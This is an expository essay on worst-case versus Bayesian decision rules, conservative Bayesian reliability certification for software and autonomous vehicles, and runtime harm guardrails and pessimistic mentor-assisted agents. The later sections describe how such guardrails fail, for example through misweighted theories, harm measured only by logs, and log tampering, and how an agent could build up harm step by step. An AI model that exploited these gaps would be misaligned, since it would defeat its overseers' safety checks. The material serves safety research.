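These axioms hold exactly when the person ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of priors. This set is unique. If it contains a single prior, the person is a Bayesian, and if it contains every prior, the person ranks options by their worst-case value.

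The two sides disagree about when mixing two options with a third should leave the preference between them unchanged. Under the Bayesian axiom, this should hold for any third option, including a risky one. In Raskin's problem, *a* and *b* are equally good in the worst case, so by this axiom, mixing each of them half and half with *b* should give two equally good options. One mixture is a coin toss between *a* and *b*, and the other is just *b*. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the axiom ignores hedging, since the coin toss protects against both environments. A Bayesian would answer that there is nothing to hedge, because only one environment is real. The axioms cannot settle this disagreement or determine which priors the developer should include in the set.

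### Attackers and concentrated harm

How often an environment occurs may depend on which agent the company ships. Attackers who know about D's weakness will try to create environment 100, but they have no reason to do so if the company ships C. A Bayesian can allow for this by forecasting the attacks on each agent. If attackers force a share of D's runs into environment 100 and the rest fall evenly across all 100 environments, C becomes the better choice once that share passes about 1%. This works in principle, but unlike the worst-case score, it requires a separate prior for each agent and a forecast of what attackers will discover.

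Another argument for the worst case is about fairness. Suppose there are 100,000 customers, 1,000 in each environment, and each runs the agent once. C would harm about 100 of them, one in each environment. D would harm about 50, all in the same environment. Averaging gives every harmed customer equal weight, so it favors D.

A Bayesian developer can give concentrated harm more weight, for example by squaring the expected number of harmed customers in each group. C then scores 100 and D scores 2,500, so the developer prefers C. This changes what the developer is averaging. According to Savage, von Neumann pointed out that when a venture can only succeed or fail, its utility can be set at 1 for success and 0 for failure without loss of generality. The average value for a single run is then its expected utility, so a developer who is concerned about concentration has to score whole groups. Someone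 must choose how steeply that score rises with expected harm, and that choice may be as hard to defend as a choice of prior.

### Least favourable priors are not beliefs

The worst-case optimum equals the lowest Bayesian optimum, but a cautious developer need not believe the least favourable prior. In the choice between C and D, every prior that gives environment 100 a weight of at least 2% is least favourable. One of them puts 2% of customers there and another puts all of them there. No developer could believe both, but both give the same correct bound: no choice between C and D, even a random one, guarantees a failure rate below 0.1%.

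These priors also depend on things unrelated to where customers are. If D's failure rate in environment 100 were 10%, the threshold would fall from 2% to 1% even if no customer moved. In Savage's estimation problem, the least favourable prior for the failure rate is centered on 1/2, and its standard deviation falls from about 0.15 for 100 runs to 0.03 for 100,000, although planning a longer test shouldn't change a tester's opinion of an agent.

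Grünwald and Halpern describe worst-case planning as a game against a bookie who picks the probabilities, but acknowledge that most real decision-makers face no such opponent. The bookie's probabilities are used to calculate a good policy, and a company would be misusing them if it published them as an estimate of its customer base.

### Plans that an observation overturns

If an agent has a single prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, a plan that was optimal before an observation is still optimal afterwards. Economists call this property *dynamic consistency*. An agent that updates a set of priors and then plans for the worst case among them can lose it.

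Grünwald and Halpern give an example in which a person must predict whether Y is 0 or 1, knowing that it is 1 with probability 2/3. They first see X, also 0 or 1, which may be related to Y in any way. The best worst-case plan is to ignore X and predict 1, which is wrong with probability 1/3. But once the person sees X, the updated probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, because X might always match Y or never match it. The best worst-case choice is now a coin toss, which is wrong half the time. This happens whichever value X takes, so the person knows before seeing X that they will switch to a worse plan.

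The same flaw appears in the card game with one draw. The best plan is to guess the card seen, which succeeds with probability 2/3 in both environments. Suppose the player starts with every possible prior and updates each one after the draw. The updated set still contains every possible prior, because a prior that was nearly certain of the wrong deck can remain nearly certain of it. A player who plans again for the worst case after the draw will therefore toss a coin and succeed with probability 1/2. This player learns nothing, however many cards are drawn.

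Grünwald and Halpern attribute the problem to confusing two games. If the bookie has to choose before the observation, the original plan is right both before and after the observation. If the bookie may choose afterwards, tossing a coin is right from the start. An agent whose environment is fixed before the run is in the first game and should keep to its plan. A learned policy with fixed weights does this automatically, but an agent that recalculates its worst case at every step does not.

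In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) proved that, for preferences like Gilboa and Schmeidler's, dynamic consistency requires a rectangular set of priors. In a rectangular set, combining any of the set's probabilities for the next observation with any of its probabilities for what follows gives a prior that is also in the set. Meeting this requirement can add possibilities that the person knows to be false, as with rectangular sets of models.

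Their example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, of which between 15 and 45 are blue. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3. A bet on "red or green" is sure only of 1/2, so a cautious person prefers the first. Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't green. The first bet now wins only on blue, with a probability that could be as low as 1/3, and the second wins only on red, with a probability of at least 2/5. The person wants to switch. (Had the ball been green, both bets would have won.)

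Enlarging the set of priors until it is rectangular removes the inconsistency. But the enlarged set allows probabilities of red from 20% to about 56%, although the person knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. It also reverses the first preference, because the guaranteed probability of "blue or green" falls to 4/9. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such cases, though they find it natural in many economic models.

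### Compromises between the two scores

*Γ-minimax* uses a set of priors, Γ, that the developer considers reasonable, and ranks each policy by its worst average over that set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms support this rule, and reliability assessors apply the same idea to operating data. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed what is now called the *restricted Bayes* rule. The developer limits the worst-case risk to somewhat above the lowest achievable level, then picks the policy with the best average under a guessed prior from those within the limit. *Minimax regret* compares a policy in each environment with the best available policy there, and minimizes the largest shortfall.

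The table applies these standards to C and D, assuming that the company must ship one or the other.

| Standard | Agent C | Agent D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure, equal weights | 0.1% | 0.05% | D |
| Worst-case failure | 0.1% | 5% | C |
| Γ-minimax, w between 0.5% and 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.075% | D |
| Γ-minimax, w between 0.5% and 4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | C |
| Restricted Bayes, equal weights, worst-case limit 1% | within limit | over limit | C |
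| Largest regret | 0.1 points | 4.9 points | C |

Under Γ-minimax, the company only needs to know whether w could exceed 2%, which it can often determine from data. If a random sample of 1,000 customers includes ten in environment 100, the company can say with 95% confidence that w is below about 1.7%, and choose D. Grünwald and Halpern also proved a counterpart to the minimax equality for decisions that follow one observation. The best guaranteed average over a closed, convex set of priors equals the Bayesian optimum for the worst prior in the set.

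If the company may pick an agent at random for each run, the restricted Bayes rule uses D in about 18% of runs. The worst-case failure rate is then exactly 1%, and the average under equal weights is 0.091%. This seems a poor trade, because the worst case is ten times higher and the average falls by less than a tenth. A limit of 5% would allow D in every run and halve the average. With Hodges and Lehmann's rule, the developer can see this trade but still has to choose the limit.

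If the policy is again chosen at random, using D in 2% of runs minimizes the largest regret, bringing it down to 0.098 points. Some training methods use regret to choose environments because it gives no weight to those that are hopeless for every policy. Using regret instead of failure makes no difference to a Bayesian, because subtracting the best available result in each environment lowers every policy's average failure by the same amount.

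Savage discusses an objection to minimax regret by the statistician Herman Chernoff, which matters for anyone who wants to use it in certification. Adding an option can change the ranking of the others. In this invented example, the company must again ship a single agent:

| | Failure in environment 1 | Failure in environment 2 | Largest regret, E and F only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
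| Agent E | 2% | 6% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Agent F | 5% | 4% | 3 points | 4 points |
| Agent G | 10% | 0% | | 8 points |

Agent E has lower regret than agent F until agent G is added to the comparison. F then has lower regret than E, although G has the largest regret of the three. A regulator who certified agents by regret might have to reverse a decision because a competitor released an agent that the regulator would reject. The average under a fixed prior and the worst-case value don't have this problem, because each depends only on the agent's own results.

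## Certificates from operating data and a set of priors

A company that cannot defend one prior may still be able to defend a few facts about it. Assessors of safety-critical software, such as nuclear plant protection systems, use these facts in a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor writes down only the prior knowledge that the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that this software fails on at most one demand in 10,000". (A demand is one occasion on which the software has to act, which for the file agent is one run.) Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The assessor updates each of them on the operating record by Bayes' rule and reports the lowest resulting confidence that the software is safe enough.

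The priors are distributions over the unknown failure rate of one finished system, not over environments. The operating data are counts of that system's successes and failures, so the method applies equally well to a learned policy and to hand-written code.

### Deriving the worst prior

Let x be the failure rate. The assessor has prior confidence θ that x is at most p₀, and knows nothing else. The system then handles n demands without a failure, and the company wants to claim that x is at most c, where c is larger than p₀. If every demand fails independently with probability x, the probability of no failures in n demands is (1 − x)ⁿ.

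Let S be the total prior weight on rates up to c, after the weight at each rate x is multiplied by (1 − x)ⁿ, and let U be the same total for rates above c. By Bayes' rule, the confidence in the claim is S/(S + U). It is lowest when S is as small as possible and U is as large as possible.

- The weight θ lies at or below p₀. Within that range a clean record is least probable at p₀ itself, so S is at least θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ.
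- The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above p₀. Between p₀ and c it would add to S. Above c it adds to U, and it adds most just above c, where a clean record is most probable.

The worst prior therefore has two points, and it gives:

lowest confidence = θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − c)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, p₀ = 0.0001 and c = 0.001:

- n = 1,000: 0.9 × 0.9048 / (0.9 × 0.9048 + 0.1 × 0.3677) ≈ 0.957
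- n = 3,000: 0.9 × 0.7408 / (0.9 × 0.7408 + 0.1 × 0.0497) ≈ 0.993

This is the failure-free case of a theorem that Zhao, Robu and colleagues proved for autonomous vehicles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

The assessor reaches 95% confidence after 830 clean runs, whereas the classical test needs 2,995 for the same 0.1% limit. The saving comes entirely from θ, the assessor's prior confidence of 90%. With a prior confidence of 10%, the assessor would need 5,710 clean runs, and at about 56% the two methods need the same number. Unlike the classical 95%, the Bayesian 95% is a probability that this system is good, given what the assessor believed beforehand.

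One failure lowers the confidence far more than one success raises it. Suppose run 3,001 fails, and the assessor has also ruled out failure rates below one in a million. A system with a rate near zero would very rarely fail, so the failure is evidence against very low rates. The worst prior now places its 90% at one in a million instead of at p₀, and the confidence drops from 99.3% to 15%. Raising it to 95% takes about 4,700 more clean runs, or about 9,300 if the lower limit is one in 100 million. If the assessor cannot rule out rates arbitrarily close to zero, no number of clean runs is enough.

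### Why the constraints matter so much

Bordais and Raskin's theorem also involves a search for the worst prior, but it lets the designer choose a different policy for each prior, and a policy's average value is linear in the prior. If a policy averages 0.8 under one prior and 0.9 under another, it averages 0.85 under an equal mixture of them. Posterior confidence isn't linear in the prior, because it is a ratio with the prior in both the numerator and the denominator. A prior that puts all its probability on a failure rate of p₀ gives a confidence of 1 whatever the operating record, and one that puts it all on a rate just above c gives 0. After 3,000 clean runs, an equal mixture of these two priors gives 93.7%.

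If the assessor states no constraint, the set of priors includes one that assigns probability 1 to the system being bad. No record can change that prior, so the lowest confidence stays at zero. This is also why the card player who started with every possible prior learned nothing from any number of draws. Any confidence above zero therefore depends on the assessor's constraints, which also limit the claims the method can support. As Zhao and colleagues point out, no amount of clean driving supports a claim tighter than p₀, because a prior that puts its weight θ exactly at p₀ fits everything the assessor has stated.

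The ratio is still easy to minimize. The confidence is at least φ under every allowed prior exactly when S − φ(S + U) never falls below zero. This expression is linear in the prior, so the assessor can look for the rate that makes it smallest in each range separately. Below c that is the rate under which the record is least probable, and above c it is the rate under which the record is most probable, which is how the two-point prior arose. Salako and Muhammad (2026) prove a general version in *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints*. If the assessor fixes the probabilities of n separate ranges, they need to search only priors with n points, one in each range, and each average they also fix adds at most one point. Salako and Muhammad's algorithm starts with a guess for φ, finds the worst points, recalculates φ from them and repeats.

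### Road tests of autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues' 2019 paper responded to a widely cited RAND Corporation study that used classical statistics to calculate how far autonomous vehicles must drive to demonstrate their safety. The fatality rate for American drivers in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Under the classical method, a vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Zhao and colleagues supposed that the developer had aimed for a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the developer succeeded needs 69 million miles, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles by 2020.

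The remaining dispute is about what justifies the 90%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests that it could come from simulation, from the history of similar systems, or from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle without using machine learning. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means, but not the learned driving policy itself, so the argument is strongest for vehicles whose safety depends least on that policy. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce road testing and finds no standard method for turning expert knowledge or earlier results into a prior. It recommends a flat prior until there is one, which brings the required mileage back to the classical figure.

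Once the record includes fatalities, the method can require a very large number of miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that supporting a claim of at most 0.87 fatalities per 100 million miles after 43 deaths would take 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. They present the extra miles as necessary to avoid hidden optimism. But much of the difference comes from their assumption that no vehicle could have a fatality rate below one in 10¹⁵ miles, which no road test can check. The worst prior puts its 90% probability at exactly that rate, where 43 deaths would be all but impossible. With a lower limit of one in 10¹² miles, the same formula gives about 45 billion miles.

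### A prior that is worst for one claim can be optimistic for another

The 2020 paper also warns against reusing a worst-case prior. An assessor might want the expected failure rate instead of the confidence in a limit. The worst prior for that claim still puts θ at p₀, but puts the rest at a different rate, one low enough to survive the record and high enough to raise the expectation. Applied to the file agent after 300 clean runs, with θ, p₀ and c as before, the two priors give:

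| Prior used | Confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst for confidence (remaining 10% just above 0.1%) | 92.2% | 0.017% |
| Worst for the expected rate (remaining 10% at 0.355%) | 96.2% | 0.023% |

An assessor who needs 95% confidence and uses the second prior would pass an agent that should fail. Using the first prior to estimate the expected failure rate understates it by about a quarter. Such errors are always optimistic because, by definition, no other allowed prior is worse than the right one. A regulator therefore cannot publish one "conservative prior" for general use.

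### Predicting the next demands

Customers may care less about a system's failure rate than about whether it will get through the next year without failing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for this purpose, the one that gives the lowest probability that the software will handle its next m demands without failing. The assessor can assign prior probabilities to any number of failure-rate ranges. If no failures have been observed, the worst prior places the probability in each range as close as possible to a single critical rate, which is again low enough that the software could plausibly have run without failure so far, but high enough that it could fail later.

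In one special case, an assessor is 90% confident that the software cannot fail, perhaps because of a mathematical proof that might contain a mistake, and knows nothing else about its failure rate. After n demands without a failure, the probability of another n without a failure is at least 97.4%, whatever n is. If u is the probability that faulty software survives n demands, the probability of surviving n more is (0.9 + 0.1u²)/(0.9 + 0.1u), which is lowest when u is about 0.487. A single failure removes this guarantee, because it shows that the software can fail and the assessor has no other information about how often.

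After a failure, the assessor generally needs at least three ranges of failure rate to get a result above zero. The middle range, between near-perfection and everything else, requires evidence that the failure rate is very low but not zero. To support a 99% probability of 46 demands without another failure, this range must end below a rate of about 0.022%. Otherwise, even an unlimited run of successes will not be enough.

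Salako and Muhammad compare their results with those under a uniform prior. They keep only the probabilities it assigns to three ranges of failure rates and let everything else about the prior vary. For the 99% claim about 46 demands, the uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands. The worst prior with the same three probabilities requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges divide. For two other claims that also take 4,602 demands under the uniform prior, the worst-case requirement reaches almost 52,000. Most of the assurance from this seemingly neutral prior therefore comes from its exact shape within the ranges, which no evidence supports.

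Suppose software fails during a test and the fault is then fixed. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start the count again.

### When the record leaves out the type of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even a cautious method may not make incomplete data safe to use. Its example is a monitor that checks each movement an autonomous vehicle plans, and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing something dangerous (a false negative). Nobody can observe what would have happened without an intervention, so analysts have to use simulation to sort failures into these types. Because this takes work,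 a company may have only a count of failures, not broken down by type.

The paper's four theorems cover the combinations of two conditions: whether the record gives the type of each failure, and whether the assessor has set a lower limit on each type's rate or only on the total. The numbers come from the road tests, with 90% prior confidence in a total failure rate of at most 1.09 in 10 billion classifications. If there are no failures, all four require the same number of classifications. The table shows what happens if the monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean classifications.

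| Type of failure recorded? | Lower limit set on | Further clean classifications to regain 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No | the total, or each type | about 10 billion |
| Yes | each type | about 10 trillion |
| Yes | the total only | no number is enough |

So the assessor with the poorer record reaches the more reassuring conclusion, even though both assessors use a worst-case method.

The same mechanism applies on a smaller scale to the file agent, which can lose a file by deleting the wrong one or by filling the disk. After 3,000 clean runs and one failure of unknown type, the lowest confidence was 15%. If the record shows that the failure was a wrong deletion, and the assessor has set a lower limit of one in two million on the rate of each type, the lowest confidence falls to 6%. Under the worst prior, a good agent's failures are nearly all full disks, so a wrong deletion counts heavily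 against this agent being good. If the assessor has set a lower limit only on the total rate, the worst prior can assign a good agent no chance of deleting the wrong file, and the confidence is zero.

Salako and Muhammad also show how to restore the guarantee when the record doesn't give failure types. The assessor should calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and report the lowest. With two failures, there are three combinations to check. This works because, under any single prior, the confidence given "one failure, type unknown" is a weighted average of the confidences given each type, so it cannot be below the smaller of them. The restored guarantee covers the types the assessor has listed.

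### The operating profile

A system's failure rate depends on how it is used. Engineers describe that use with an *operational profile*, a probability distribution over the demands that users make. The profile plays the same role as a prior over environments, so the failure rate that an assessor bounds is an average. Conservative Bayesian inference takes the worst case over beliefs about that average, not over environments, so it gives no separate guarantee for customers without a backup.

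*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies sets of priors to language models and makes the profile an explicit input. Its benchmark results for two older OpenAI models show why the profile matters. GPT-4o solved more of the basic programming tasks than the smaller GPT-4o mini (47% against 44%), but answered far fewer questions correctly on one reading test (55% against 82%). A software firm and a school could therefore reasonably disagree about which model is more reliable.

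Their model assumes that every task starts in a fresh session and that tasks succeed or fail independently. They say that agents with memory or tools break this assumption and need a different kind of model. The file agent breaks it because anything it deletes in one session is still missing in the next. In a 2026 study of failure records, Salako and Muhammad test how much depends on independence by letting the assessor doubt it. With any doubt, the lowest confidence rises at first as clean classifications accumulate, then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean run starts to look like evidence of a long spell of easy conditions rather than evidence about the monitor.

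The same difficulty is more acute in a new deployment context. Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider a vehicle that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, enough for 95% confidence there, and is about to move to a second. The assessor has some confidence that the second city is no more dangerous for the vehicle. The same mathematics applies to a software update tested on the same roads.

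| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |
| 10% or less | no number is enough |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the number needed. The third row exceeds the 69 million miles that an assessor starting from nothing in the second city would apparently need, because the 69 million relied on 90% confidence that the vehicle had met its design goal. In the second city, the assessor has only the weaker belief that the vehicle is probably no worse there than in the first. When the assessor is 80% confident of this, more clean miles in the first city raise the number needed in the second past a certain point. They make it more likely that the first city was exceptionally safe for this vehicle, without reducing the doubt about the second.

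Trend forecasts, which developers who update often may want to use instead, are useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims, according to Zhao and colleagues. An update that makes the vehicle more dangerous leaves the forecast unchanged until the next failure. In the 2019 study, they fitted eight statistical models to 51 months of data on Waymo's *disengagements*, the occasions when a human driver took over. After correcting the models for bias, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. The number of disengagements also depends on the drivers, who may intervene less as they come to trust the software.

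Betschinske and colleagues add that even small software changes can shift behavior enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative. If a language-model agent gets new weights every few months, a developer who accepts this and follows their advice to use a flat prior needs about 3,000 new failure-free runs after each update to claim a failure rate below 0.1%.

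## Bounds on harm computed while the agent runs

A developer who certifies an agent before release has to allow for every environment the agent might meet. Once the agent is running, its observations start to rule some of them out. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this evidence to check each action just before the agent takes it. A separate program, the *guardrail*, estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold.

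A *theory* is a complete description of the world, including how harm arises in it, and here corresponds to an environment. A theory's *posterior* is its weight after updating on everything observed so far using Bayes' rule.

### Three theories about one folder

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others can outweigh the correct one. If it always follows its most alarmed member, it never underestimates the risk, but a single far-fetched fear can block any action. Their guardrail therefore looks for a theory that is both plausible and cautious. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate.

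Suppose the file agent wants to delete a folder of old drafts. It can delete the folder directly or first copy it to its own archive. There are three theories about the customer's system: a nightly backup works properly, a mirrored backup immediately copies every deletion, or a faulty script wipes the disk and everything attached to it whenever anyone deletes anything. The figures are invented.

| Theory | Weight | Harm if the agent deletes directly | Harm if it archives a copy first |
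|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | 0.9000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mirrored backup | 0.0999 | 30% | 1% |
| Faulty script | 0.0001 | 100% | 100% |

For direct deletion, the products are 0.0009, 0.02997 and 0.0001, so the guardrail uses the mirrored backup's 30%. With a threshold of 5%, the three ways of estimating harm lead to different decisions:

| Estimate | Direct deletion | Deletion after archiving |
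|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 3.1%, allow | 0.2%, allow |
| Theory with the largest product | 30%, block | 1%, allow |
| Worst theory | 100%, block | 100%, block |

The average of 3.1% is far below the 30% risk for customers with mirrored backups.

### The bound for independent observations

The guarantee for the largest-product estimate depends on *posterior consistency*, which means that the posterior concentrates on the true theory as data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that there are finitely or countably many theories, and that no two theories give the same distribution. They also assume that the true theory is among these and has a prior weight above zero. Under these assumptions, the true theory's posterior probability tends to 1 with probability 1.

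This follows from a theorem that J. L. Doob published in 1949. The theorem holds whichever theory is true, except for a set of theories with total prior weight zero. That set cannot include a theory with positive weight, so the theorem holds for every positive-weight theory on the list.

After some number of observations N, the true theory therefore always has the largest posterior. Let p* be its posterior and h* its harm probability, and let p and h be the same quantities for the theory with the largest product. From then on:

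p* × h ≥ p × h ≥ p* × h*

The first step holds because p* is the largest posterior, and the second because p × h is the largest product. Dividing by p* gives h ≥ h*, so the estimate is at least the true probability of harm.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows when N has passed. After N, the most probable theory is the true one, so the guardrail could use that theory's harm probability and be exactly right. Caution is useful before N, but only the second inequality is guaranteed then, and it limits the true harm probability to at most h × p/p*. The estimate can be far too low if the true theory is much less probable than the chosen one.

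In the example, this can happen if the agent looks through old snapshots and finds a file that someone deleted last month. Suppose the probability of finding such a file is 0.9 with a nightly backup or the faulty script, and 0.01 with a mirrored backup. The mirrored backup's weight then falls from about 10% to 0.12%. The nightly backup now has the largest product, so the estimate for direct deletion drops from 30% to 0.1%, which is lower than the new average of 0.15%. If the backup is actually mirrored, the guardrail will allow an action with a 30% risk.

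### The bound for observations that depend on earlier actions

An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent draws. The true theory's posterior probability may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior. Bengio and colleagues show that, for any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior.

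The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior. In the card game with a prior weight of 1/4 on environment 1, suppose that environment 1 is the true one. The inverse starts at 4, and the first draw changes it as follows:

- Card 1 (probability 2/3): the posterior becomes 2/5 and its inverse 2.5.
- Card 2 (probability 1/3): the posterior becomes 1/7 and its inverse 7.

The expected inverse after the draw is 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 7 = 4, the same as before. In general, the expected inverse never rises, because the true probability of each observation cancels against the same probability in Bayes' rule. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a stock whose price never rises in expectation, where an investor has at most a 5% chance of multiplying their money by 20.

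The guardrail for this case ranks the theories by posterior probability, from highest to lowest. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate of the probability of harm is the highest given by any theory it keeps.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least the true harm probability at every step and for every action. This is because the true theory's posterior then stays above α with that probability. When it does, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, because the combined posterior is never more than 1.

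With α = 0.001, the guardrail in the example keeps the two backup theories and drops the faulty script. After the agent finds one old file, the mirrored-backup theory still has a high enough posterior (0.12%) for the guardrail to keep it, so the guardrail continues to block direct deletion. After the agent finds a second old file, the guardrail drops that theory, and the estimate falls to 0.1%.

For δ = 5%, this α protects customers whose true theory has prior weight above 2%, which includes the mirrored backup but not the script. Protecting customers with the script would require an α below 0.000005. The guardrail would then keep the script theory and block every deletion, as a pure worst-case rule does. The agent could never disprove the script theory, because only a deletion can test it.

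Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound, which divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior weight. This bound is often useless because it exceeds 100%. For direct deletion with a mirrored backup and δ = 5%, it is about 600%.

### When the true theory has no prior weight

Both guarantees fail if the true theory has a prior weight of zero, because no evidence can raise its posterior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin, and the same example works with cards. Suppose the deck holds equal numbers of card 1 and card 2, but the player considers only the two original decks. Each draw doubles or halves the odds between them with equal probability. After 100 draws, one card typically leads by about ten, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 for one wrong deck. With more draws, the player will become almost certain of the other wrong deck, then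 of the first again, and so on forever.

In other cases, the posterior settles on whichever listed theory best predicts the observations, but that theory may still be wrong about harm. For example, a theory that assumes there are no mirrored backups could correctly predict every folder listing until a customer first tries to restore a file. If every listed theory assigns a low probability of harm to a dangerous action, the guardrail will allow that action, and collecting more data may not help.

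A similar problem arises when the guardrail learns about harm from a log. One theory may describe the harm that occurs, while another describes the harm that the log records. While the log works, both theories predict the same data, so the evidence can't distinguish them. If the log fails, the evidence will favor the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories until the first failure. If tampering with the log is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

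### A test with exploding levers

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated machine with ten levers, each with some of ten possible features. A hidden list determines which features are worth one point, and pulling a lever gives a reward equal to its total points plus random noise. The agent knows each lever's features but not the hidden list, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories of what the list contains, all with the same prior weight. The agent prefers levers that it expects to give high rewards, but the machine explodes if a reward exceeds a fixed limit. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every lever.

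They ran 10,000 episodes and varied the threshold above which the guardrail rejects a lever:

| Harm estimate used by the guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory, for comparison | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Average over theories | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Theory with the largest product | Very cautious, like the next row |
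| Worst theory kept, α near 0 | Rejected almost every lever, so few explosions and little reward |
| Worst theory kept, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Worst theory kept, α near 1 | Rarely rejected a lever, with frequent explosions |

A guardrail with a 10% threshold is unsafe even if it uses the true theory, because 25 pulls that each carry a 10% risk would cause an explosion 93% of the time.

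The experiment doesn't show a clear advantage over averaging. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and at such low values the guardrail blocks almost everything. At large α, the estimates were at or above the true harm probability more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous levers. For levers with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimates were usually too low.

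### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already built this kind of caution into the agent itself. At each step, the agent adds environments to a set, most probable first, until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over this set.

Such an agent avoids anything new, so it needs a *mentor*, which is a person or trusted policy that can choose actions for it. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. It asks for help when the modeled mentor would earn sufficiently more in that environment than the agent's own worst-case reward, or when that worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's expected reward eventually matches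 or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. They gave no rate for either result.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for example the deletion of a customer's last copy of a file. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, but a program must be able to recognize it within set limits on time and memory. Let w be the prior weight of the true environment. The theorem also uses a copy of the true environment in which every reward after E is zero, with a prior weight of c × w. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through an action chosen by the mentor, is at least:

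1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Until E happens, the true environment and the copy predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at c. By the argument about inverses, the true environment's posterior is unlikely to fall far, so the copy's is unlikely to as well. The environments outside the agent's set have a combined posterior below 1 − β, so the set must include the copy while the copy's posterior is above 1 − β. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either finds a better action or asks the mentor.

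The theorem can require extreme pessimism. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, keeping the failure probability to 5% requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor choose every action at first, since the evidence from this period could considerably raise the true environment's weight.

The theorem also restricts only the step that completes E. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails with a fair coin, and heads gives more reward. The agent learns to choose heads more often, so an observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This event is certain to happen when the agent runs but unlikely if the mentor makes every choice. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably leaves the final choice to the mentor, but its earlier choices made the event possible. Harm could build up gradually in the same way.

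### Work in 2025 and 2026

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves similar caution by averaging over possible environments. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes environments where the reward can fall to −L, a large loss. If the posterior probability of receiving −L at every future step is q, the expected reward per step is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. The agent hands control to a mentor when its best expected reward is −1 or lower, so it always does so once q reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% for L = 999.

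The prior includes every computable environment, so for any simple event that has never happened, there are some environments in which it triggers the loss. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if L is large enough, the agent never causes such an event until a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event. This guarantee has no failure probability and, unlike the 2020 theorem, doesn't depend on the true environment's weight.

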